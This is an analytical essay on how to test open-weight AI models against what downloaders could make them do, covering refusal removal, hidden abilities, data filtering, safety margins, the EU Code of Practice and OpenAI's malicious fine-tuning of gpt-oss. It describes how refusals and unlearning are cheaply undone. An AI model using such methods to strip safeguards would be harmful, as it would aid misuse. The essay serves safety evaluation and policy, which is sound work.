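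The two schemes also divide technical skill differently. The taxonomy puts everyone who can fine-tune a model's weights at the same technical level, whether they run LoRA on one server or retrain the whole model, and separates the two cases by money, staff and equipment. A regulator could use the four tiers for a first sorting and then write out two or three full profiles for each kind of harm, since nobody could test all 12,500.

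### An upper limit on the class

An actor who could train an equally capable model on their own gains little from the release. The relevant downloaders are therefore those who can improve the model but could not have built it.

"Could not have built it" needs a precise meaning, however. Suppose a small AI company could train a model that scores 50 on the danger scale used earlier. The published model scores 45, so the company could have built it. But if the company downloads the weights and spends its whole budget improving them, it can reach 66. Excluding the company because it could have built the released model would overlook that the release takes it past the threshold of 60.

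It is better to ask whether an actor could have reached the threshold without the weights. Let $B(a)$ be the highest capability that actor $a$ could reach by training a model from scratch with the same resources and in the same time. The class of downloaders in the formula for reachable capability then becomes

$$D = \{a : B(a) < T\}$$

and the model crosses the threshold if anyone in this class can get it to $T$ or above. $B(a)$ covers only what an actor could build. Other models that the actor could download matter too, but they belong to the comparison with what is already available.

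The next table applies this limit to five actors, with invented scores and a threshold of 60.

| Actor | Best it could build alone | Best it could get from the weights | Does it put the release over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a leading AI laboratory | 74 | 76 | No, because it could pass 60 anyway |
| State without one | 20 | 64 | Yes |
| Small AI company | 50 | 66 | Yes |
| Five-person criminal group | 0 | 50 | No, if it works alone |
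| Biology start-up | 15 | 64 | Yes |

The limit still admits actors who only just fall short of it, such as a group with 95% of the money needed to build a dangerous model, so the assumed budget also has to be well below the cost of building one. If a model at the threshold costs $100 million to train, the budget could be a tenth of that, or $10 million. In the taxonomy, large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs between $1 million and $10 million, and training a frontier model costs more than $10 million. A $10 million budget would therefore pay for the fine-tuning and still be far below the assumed cost of building. Choosing a tenth is a judgement, and evidence on the most expensive operations is limited. The budget should also fall if training from scratch gets cheaper.

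### A state, a criminal group and a start-up

States vary too much to treat as one class. A state with a leading laboratory falls outside the limit, though using a public model would still save it some money and perhaps give it deniability. But if that state would need two years to build an equal model and the rule allows only six months of work, it counts as unable to build one. A release far ahead of every national programme would therefore bring even strong states back within the limit.

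Most states have no such laboratory, but some of them could pay for expert retraining. In February 2026, according to the taxonomy, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. If the weights were published, such a programme could also retrain the model in secret on its own data.

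Money alone does not show whether an actor could have built a model. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, spent the equivalent of about $69 million on its sarin programme. A sect with the same money today would not necessarily have the engineers or chips to train a frontier model, but it might be able to hire a few people to retrain one. It should count as a downloader even though its budget is above $10 million. The test would still use the lower budget, so it would understate what this group could do.

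Criminal groups fall inside the limit almost by definition, but many could not alter a model much. The taxonomy's example is a group of five people with between $50,000 and $1 million and a time horizon of up to a week. They can build tools around a model but don't retrain it. But Conti, a ransomware group, spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, and a group of that size could presumably pay for serious retraining if it expected a profit. A test meant to cover organised cybercrime should be based on a group like Conti rather than the group of five.

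Terrorists usually have much less than $10 million. Of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost $50,000 or less, which is a fair objection to assuming a $10 million adversary for every kind of harm. For catastrophic attacks, though, the rare well-funded group matters more, and a poorly funded group may be able to use a model that someone else paid to improve.

The start-up is the hardest case. It might have specialist data, good engineers and a few million dollars, but it could not have trained the original model, and it has no wish to hurt anyone. A standard that counted only people who intend harm would exclude it, even though the start-up might make a more dangerous version of the model than any criminal group could.

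### How tiers leak

In a footnote to its review of OpenAI's tests, METR noted that OpenAI had not asked it to determine whether gpt-oss would pose risks if an actor with more resources than the assumed adversary increased the model's dangerous abilities, by accident or on purpose. METR's example was a biology start-up that extensively retrained the model and then released the weights for others to build on. This case was outside OpenAI's threat model (its account of who might misuse the model and how).

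The omission matters because the tiers describe what people can do by themselves. Suppose the graduate researcher can get the original model to score 47. If the start-up raises the score to 64 and publishes the improved model, he might get 62 from it without retraining it himself, still on a budget below $1,000. A test that imitated only him would have missed the danger, as would a test that imitated only ill-intentioned groups with more money.

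The downloader gets the new weights and any scaffold that the start-up publishes, but not its staff, private data or laboratory, or the computing power needed to run the model at length. This is why his hypothetical score is 62 rather than 64. An unskilled user might get much less from the same file, particularly in biology, where failed experiments may be hard to diagnose without experience. Republication therefore narrows the difference between tiers without removing it.

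Unlike a criminal group, a start-up or university laboratory might publish its improved model openly, because it wants users or academic credit and regards its work as ordinary biology. Start-ups that sell access to their models have a commercial reason not to. But a group's intent is a poor guide to whether its alterations matter, so the reference class should include any group that could plausibly publish an improved version, as well as those that would misuse one.

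Until groups like the start-up are reliably under the same rule as the original developer, a test of the original model that ignores them will miss a plausible route to harm. If every such group had to answer for its own release by testing it against the same threshold, the original developer might not need to anticipate their work, which would be a good reason to leave them out of the class. But a start-up in another country may face no such duty, and people could keep using its version whoever the law held responsible.

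### Whether size keeps people out

Very large models are expensive to run, which for a time limits how many downloaders can use them. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows roughly how much this might cost. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs about $40,000, according to the taxonomy. Holding the compressed 1.4-terabyte model takes 18 chips, or about $720,000, and holding the full 5.6 terabytes takes 70, or $2.8 million. These sums leave out the servers and the extra memory the model needs while running, and full retraining takes considerably more hardware.

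A skilled developer with one server of eight H100s could not load even the compressed version of the model. If every downloader had to buy the hardware, most would be professional teams and richer actors.

But people can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and a team that needs them for two weeks pays a small part of the purchase price. Ordinary users can pay a company that hosts the model for each request. A respectable host would probably refuse to serve a version that had visibly been trained for weapons work, and it could keep records of what its customers asked. But it might well serve the biology start-up's version, which would look like a legitimate scientific tool. A model's size is therefore a better barrier against openly malicious versions than against useful ones with dangerous side effects.

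The barrier also weakens with time. Chips gain memory and fall in price, and compression improves, so more people will be able to run the same model in two years. Epoch AI found that new models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. If that continues, the capability may spread even faster, and someone who can't afford to run Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026 may have a comparable model at home by the end of 2027, whether or not Moonshot published its weights.

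A developer can fairly exclude poorer actors from a test of what people could do soon after release, but not from a test that covers the rule's whole period. If that period is two years, the developer should assume the reference downloader has the computing power that its budget will plausibly buy at the end of it. The developer can't observe future prices, but forecasting them with a margin is better than assuming they won't change.

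### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, already links how models are tested to what attackers can do. It is a voluntary code that helps developers of the most capable models comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. It lists fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra computing power among the methods. At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it similar tools.

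This wording is narrower than some summaries of it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of eight AI companies, refers to matching the capabilities of "potential misuse actors", while the original ties the actors to a scenario that the developer has written. Appendix 3.2 does not say that the actors' abilities must be realistic, but the Code's glossary sets a similar limit. As reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the glossary defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained", which excludes abilities that are merely possible.

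The appendix sets no separate standard for open weights, but publishing the weights changes what it requires. To match a misuse actor who uses a hosted model without fine-tuning, a tester needs only prompts and scaffolds. Once the weights are public, the tester also has to retrain the model. On this reading, the Code's standard is already close to reachable capability, with misuse actors as the class of downloaders.

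The weak point is that the Code requires "appropriate" scenarios but leaves developers to write them. A developer could describe a lone novice, but matching only what the novice could do would not comply, because the Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation. The developer must also report its methods to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, which can object to an implausibly weak adversary. But neither requirement specifies what budget the developer should assume the adversary has.

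The start-up that republishes is not a misuse actor, but the appendix is better read as requiring testers to match it. Someone who downloads the start-up's version and misuses it can use other people's published work to get more from the model, and a scenario that left this out would be incomplete. The Code gives this reading some support, since it tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose and lists a model's release strategy among the sources of risk. But a literal reader might still conclude that testers needn't match the start-up, so it would be safer to mention republication expressly.

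The Code does quantify an attacker elsewhere, for protecting unreleased weights from theft. Its glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's text, describes a non-state threat comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A regulator could also use this team as the minimum to assume when judging misuse. If a developer must guard its weights against such a team, it is hard to argue that the team would have no use for them. Once the weights are published, the team doesn't have to pay to steal them, so it could spend the whole €1 million on altering the model. It would need AI engineers and specialists in the relevant field instead of cybersecurity professionals, and the sum would still be too small to represent the budget of a group like Conti or a well-funded start-up.

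Even an evaluation that assumes the right actor may be too short. The European Commission's Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but a downloader can keep working for years. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about a fifth involved ten days of planning or less, but some took years. A developer can't wait years to publish. The Code instead requires a safety margin that allows for incomplete elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The margin should probably be larger for published weights because nobody can recall them.

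## What downloaders can change in a model

A downloader can stop a model from refusing requests, bring out an ability that the model has but does not show in ordinary use, or train the model to do something it could not do before.

| Change | Where the ability comes from | What it implies about the released model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | The original training | Too low wherever the model refused |
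| Bringing out ability | The original training, plus better prompts, tools or practice | Too low wherever the tester used weaker methods |
| Adding ability | The downloader's own data and computing power | May have been accurate at release |

When a downloader removes refusals or brings out ability, it shows that the demonstrated score was too low, because the ability was already in the weights when the developer published them. Adding ability is closer to building something new, although on a foundation somebody else paid for. Reachable capability includes all of these changes as long as the downloader can afford them. The difference between existing and added ability still matters because it determines what a developer can do about the danger before release, and perhaps who should be responsible for the result.

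### Refusals and model size

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. By 2023, researchers had cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1% for less than $200. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the biology start-up's version might refuse less than the original even if nobody at the company intended that.

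Whether refusals distort a score depends on the test. A model that declines to write an exploit scores zero on that task, even if it could have written one. A multiple-choice question about the underlying science is usually harmless, so models rarely refuse it and the score reflects their knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of test in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They multiplied a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with, and called the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between this product with and without safeguards. The gap widened with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, across models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

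One reason is that larger models have more dangerous knowledge to begin with, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small model answers 35% of the questions correctly and a large one 75%, and both comply with 10% of dangerous requests before the change and 90% after it. The small model's effective capability rises from 3.5% to 31.5%, a gap of 28 points, and the large model's from 7.5% to 67.5%, a gap of 60 points. The gap more than doubles even though refusal training worked equally well on both models. The finding is therefore weak evidence that safeguards get worse as models grow, but good evidence that a test with the refusals in place underestimates large models by more.

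The exact size of the gap is less reliable. A model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing among four answers, so it would show some gap. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in the same test.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before they start training, because it affects how large a model they should build. Once a model is finished, developers should run capability tests on a version that does not refuse requests.

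### Ability that is present but hidden

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. On ordinary biology tests, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about as well as keeping such text out of the training data.

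The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models that had never seen the hazardous text still lacked that knowledge. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the missing biology, so the knowledge must have been in their weights all along. This suggests that assessors can check for hidden abilities by training a model a little on an unrelated subject. If an ability comes back, the model already had it, and the score at release was too low.

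An ability can also stay hidden because nobody has used the model well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews many examples, including AlphaCode, a system that writes programs to solve competition problems. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts outperformed a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The extra attempts helped, without any change to the smaller model's weights, because the system could run each program on sample tests and discard the failures.

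Tools make it harder to tell where a model's ability comes from. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computing power of the original training. Some of the facts presumably came from the search engine rather than the weights, but a tester should still count them because a downloader can also connect a model to a search engine.

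### New ability from further training

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, started from Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model by Moonshot. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the model's general training on a large collection of text, most of it code. It used most of the computing power on passages of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained for a shorter phase on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and briefly on selected coding tasks. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the model as a coding agent.

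Cursor used the first stage to give the model more coding knowledge for the second. It studied the link by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, and reported that this training led to better results after reinforcement learning. A tester who lets a model practise dangerous tasks but gives it no new material would therefore reproduce only the second stage. Leaving out the first matters most when the reference downloader has private data, as the biology start-up does.

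Older experiments give a better idea of the gains and the computing power required. Davidson and colleagues describe work on GPT-Neo, a family of models published by the research group EleutherAI, in which models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the researchers trained on the correct ones. A million examples took about 0.04% of the computing power used in the original training. In a related experiment, a small model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% after it learned from a larger model's unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when the researchers kept only the solutions that worked.

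Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can also work for subjects broader than code. Orca is a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, fine-tuned on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning took about 200 hours on 20 chips, or roughly 2.5% of the computing power used to train LLaMA. Orca approximately matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT needed ten times as much computing power to train. They caution that such fine-tuning may help only with tasks that the examples cover.

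These improvements were cheap compared with the original training, but the models were weak by current standards and had a lot of room to improve. A downloader can add less to a model that its developer has already trained heavily on code. Cursor still considered it worthwhile to train Kimi K2.5 further, so even a model that capable had room to improve in 2026.

The GPT-Neo result also suggests that downloaders can raise a model's capability more easily in some fields than in others. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs, and often whether an exploit works. In biology, checking an idea may require an experiment that takes weeks and might fail for unrelated reasons. A downloader without a laboratory can still train a model on published papers, but can't easily filter the model's own ideas the way the GPT-Neo researchers filtered code. For the same budget, I expect larger gains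 in cyber capability than in biological capability, though these cases are too few to be sure.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can make it harder for downloaders to add an ability to a model by keeping the relevant knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biological threats. They used harmless questions about related biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

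In the filter's first step, a program searched every document for terms on a list of suspicious words and let through the more than 90% that had fewer than two matches. In the second step, a small language model selected which of the rest to discard. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that discarded every document the word search had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. On a version of the test that did not show the models a list of answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

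The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training can withstand. Those safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

The attack was small in absolute terms, though. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, which comes to $136 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. A reference downloader with $10 million could afford more than 70,000 such runs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the biology, chemistry and cyber datasets behind their test cost over $200,000 to make. That would stop the graduate researcher with less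 than $1,000, but it is only about 2% of the reference downloader's $10 million.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise method that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the safety gap that refusals leave also grows with size. But the largest model was much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, will need more extensive filtering.

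Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works for broad areas of science, but not for some narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt at filtering with gpt-oss was ineffective. Cybersecurity is an open problem for filtering because attackers and defenders need closely related knowledge.

### Supplying the missing knowledge at the time of use

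A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

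This failure is less serious than it may seem. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. The questions were also easy for a non-expert who had the summary. The experiment did not test more difficult projects, which might require someone to combine hundreds of papers and notice which of them are wrong. A model that had learned the subject might be much better at this than one reading about it for the first time.

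An assessor should give a filtered model whatever documents the reference downloader could obtain. For the start-up, these would include its private laboratory records, which no search engine can find. A test without documents would measure what the model has learned, but not what the start-up could do with it.

### Why filtering lowers reachable capability

Refusals lower the score of the model as released but hardly affect $R(w)$, the highest score that a downloader can reach, because they are easy to remove. Filtering lowers $C(w, a)$, the score that each downloader can get for its budget, because the downloader first has to spend some of that budget teaching the model the missing knowledge. The next table compares two invented models that both score 45 as released on the danger scale, where the threshold is 60. One has the dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it, and the other never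 learned it.

| Downloader's budget | Model that refuses | Model with filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 62 | 46 |
| $1 million | 65 | 57 |
| $10 million | 67 | 63 |

Filtering keeps the model below the threshold at a $1 million budget but not at $10 million, although fewer people could do the work at the higher budget. With no budget limit, the difference would disappear, which is another reason the standard has to state a limit.

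A regulator that looked only at scores at release would treat the two models alike, even if it set a lower threshold for open weights. Developers would then have no reason to choose filtering over refusal training, which is easier to add at the end of development. If the regulator tested altered versions of the models, it would reward the developer whose safeguard still worked.

### How fixed weights become more capable

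A model's reachable capability can rise after release because fine-tuning gets cheaper and because methods for using and retraining the model improve. Davidson and colleagues tried to measure how much such methods add. They express each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the training computing power to get the same improvement. If a scaffold makes a model as good as one trained with five times as much computing power, the scaffold's gain is 5.

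"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed techniques for improving trained models in 2023. Most of the techniques improved performance on at least one test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. One scaffold let GPT-3.5 try several solutions to a programming problem, run them and learn from the errors. With it, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with simple prompts, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train. Solving each problem took about 80 times as much compute as it did without the scaffold, but this is a minor expense for an attacker who needs only a few answers.

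These figures probably overstate what a new technique would add today. Davidson and colleagues relied only on published results, which tend to report successes. The gains apply to particular tests, often from a weak starting point. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but developers now train models to reason this way before release, so a downloader can't get that gain again.

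The gains from separate techniques also can't simply be added together. AlphaCode's developers applied six improvements to a billion-parameter model, one after another. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but almost all of the increase came from two of the six, and three others lowered the score. But many techniques help large models more than small ones, so a frontier model could gain more than the model in the original experiment did.

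A downloaded model can also improve as better teacher models appear. Orca's method trains a model on a stronger model's answers, so a downloader can't use it to improve the best model in the world. A year later a better model will probably exist, and the downloader can then train the old weights on its answers. If the teacher is closed, its provider may refuse dangerous questions, which limits this method for weapons work but not for general skills such as programming. If the teacher is open, a downloader might as well use it instead of the older model.

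Evidence since 2023 suggests that growth has continued but doesn't establish its rate. Cursor made Kimi K2.5 more useful for coding by training it further, and Moonshot improved on Kimi K3 within months, though perhaps not by training alone. AISI found that models solve more cyber tasks when they can generate more text, so even an unchanged model can do better as computing gets cheaper.

### A margin for later improvement

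Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should start at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. The size of such a margin can be estimated in a rough way. Let $G$ be the compute-equivalent gain from all the improvements that appear after the pre-release tests and within the period the rule covers. Let $k$ be the number of points that a tenfold increase in training computing power adds on the danger scale. The margin is then

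$$m = k \log_{10} G$$

and the developer can publish the weights if $R(w) + m$ stays below the threshold.

Model B from the earlier example scored 52 after alteration, against a threshold of 60. If later improvements are worth a factor of 20 and each tenfold increase adds 6 points, the margin is $6 \times \log_{10} 20$, or about 7.8 points. The model would then pass with a score of 59.8, just below the threshold. The next table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

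| Later improvements ($G$) | Projected score if $k = 6$ | Projected score if $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| 20 | 59.8 | 65.0 |
| 100 | 64.0 | 72.0 |

Two improvements worth factors of 5 and 20 would give the factor of 100 if they combined perfectly. Model B passes in three of the six cases, and the margin ranges from about 4 to 20 points. The evidence doesn't rule out any of these values of $G$, and $k$ may be even harder to determine, since a small gain in general ability could be enough to make a dangerous task possible. A margin of about eight points is defensible but close to a guess.

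The margin should cover only improvements that the pre-release tests left out. If the testers already used the best available scaffold and retrained the model on good data, adding the full gain from those techniques would count that gain twice. A filtered model may need a separate estimate. Its pre-release score could be low because current agents are poor at finding and combining documents, in which case the score would rise quickly as agents improved.

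Regulators could measure some of this instead of guessing, because old open weights remain available. A laboratory could take a model released two years ago, spend the reference downloader's budget on it using today's methods, and compare the result with the best that testers achieved at the time. Repeating this for several models in each field would give a range for the growth in points, without estimating $G$ and $k$ separately. Future growth might still be faster or slower, but the margin would at least be based on past measurements.

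## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous downloaders could make the model. This test is the most complete published attempt to apply the stricter standard before a release. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI argues that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. Its researchers therefore made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and tested the altered versions, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

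### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. This matches a professional team with less than $10 million, which is about the right reference downloader for catastrophic harms. The researchers used OpenAI's internal training system, which made the attacker unusually strong in one respect, since few downloaders had anything comparable in 2025.

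The thresholds came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI left self-improvement out of the retraining because it judged that gpt-oss was far from High there and that a little more training was unlikely to change this. It tested only the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

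The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web while reasoning and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at debugging laboratory procedures, so they made extra training material for that skill by having o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into published procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

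OpenAI compared the results with o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models that it did not retrain (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 mattered most for the threshold because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so an altered gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 should be below High too. This argument has little room for error in biology, where METR (2025) describes o3 as close to the High threshold. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field.

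### Biology

OpenAI used four internal biology tests. The expert baselines below come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers known mainly to people who have done the work | 63% or 80%, depending on the definition | Between the two |
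| ProtocolQA | The error in a published laboratory procedure, given the failed result | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same for procedures that are not available online | 36.4% | Below |

Retraining made the most visible difference on the free-response test. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline. Much of that gain must have come from knowledge already in the weights. A regulator who relied on demonstrated capability would have recorded no ability in a model that could outscore experts once someone removed its refusals.

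The altered model scored below the experts at debugging laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had made training data for this skill. According to the model card, every model scored below the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA, and even below 42%, the median score of the nineteen scientists with doctorates who took the test. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write up procedures they had used themselves and to describe what happens when someone gets a step wrong. Its baseline of 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts. A novice in a laboratory would probably need help with debugging, since written instructions are easier to find than an explanation of why an experiment failed.

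The comparison with o3 is closer than the study's summary suggests. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and trailed it on the other three internal tests. In the model card, however, o3 scored higher on Tacit Knowledge too. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss for the study and the release version for the card, so the scores are not exactly comparable, and a one-point lead that disappears between versions means very little. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on them, although OpenAI reports that SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough overall. Retraining seems to have brought gpt-oss roughly level with o3 on knowledge but left it behind on laboratory troubleshooting.

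The researchers tried using more compute per answer on the Tacit Knowledge questions by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer. The score did not improve, which suggests that the copies shared gaps in knowledge that voting cannot fill.

The study also included a small test of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss. It compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data it had not reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. The researchers suggest that attackers, too, may get no quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology text.

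That second inference is weaker. Half of a large literature probably still covers most of its main ideas, so a model trained on that half may gain little from the rest. But a company's private laboratory records could contain facts that appear nowhere in the model's training data. The result is also weak evidence about the much more thorough filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

### Cybersecurity

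OpenAI trained the cyber model on 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and added five simulated networks, in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retraining seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The altered model scored three points below o3.

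No model succeeded on the simulated networks without help. OpenAI rated four of the five networks easy and expected that a security professional could solve them all. The study implies that the models sometimes succeeded when given a rough plan of attack, but the model card states that none did. Either way, gpt-oss was far from able to carry out a complete attack without help in August 2025.

The researchers also tried to raise the cyber score by training the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and by having it generate several possible next steps at a time and pick the best. Neither method added more than four points.

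They also estimated how far simple persistence would take an attacker. Let $p$ be the chance of success on one attempt and $k$ the number of attempts. The researchers modelled the share of challenges solved at least once as

$$1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how much each new attempt adds. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and further attempts help less and less. Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 20%. With independent attempts, seven would be enough to pass 75%. With $\alpha$ at about 0.31, it would take 367, which is the number OpenAI estimated for the professional challenges.

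The estimate is rough. OpenAI normally ran each challenge 16 times, so if the fit relies on those runs, it extrapolates to more than twenty times as many attempts. The formula also assumes that the model would solve every challenge given enough attempts, but some may be beyond it. For a well-funded attacker who searches published source code for flaws on their own computers, 367 attempts are not many, but needing that many would be a serious obstacle on someone else's live network, where repeated failures may attract attention. The same score can therefore mean different levels of danger depending on where the attacker works.

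### Why biology moved and cyber hardly did

OpenAI attributes most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the web browser, neither of which helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The cyber model could also browse, but it did not try to in 74% of its runs, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

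In most of the remaining failures, the model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools, guessed an answer too early or abandoned approaches that were working. These mistakes had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI was not surprised that training on a few hundred security puzzles did little to correct them, because it had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks with tools.

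This is some evidence against the idea that cyber ability is easier to add than biological ability because a computer can check the answers. The training program could immediately check whether the model had found the hidden text, but the model hardly improved. The evidence is weak, though, because the training set was small and most of the biology gain was not new ability either. The one part of the biology work aimed directly at a missing skill, debugging procedures, did not bring the model up to expert level.

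If gpt-oss failed mainly because it was a poor agent, then a company that trained it to be a better agent for ordinary programming might also raise its cyber ability without intending to. Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 this kind of training. OpenAI recognises in general that harmless fine-tuning can produce dangerous abilities, but its researchers trained the cyber model on security challenges rather than on a broad range of programming tasks.

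### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to comment on its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's, but METR's table lists eight as implemented.

The review changed the test. METR had asked OpenAI to check ProtocolQA again and to train the model on material closer to it. OpenAI replaced an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added the procedures with errors inserted by o3. In response to outside comments, it also reported refusals separately from failures of ability, so readers can see how much refusals lowered a score. OpenAI declined some requests, including one to score the models on the best of several attempts on every test. It had already done this for some tests and expected little benefit from doing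 it for the rest.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. METR says the approval process did not alter its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft. The review is therefore good evidence that the tests improved, but not that METR agreed with the decision to release.

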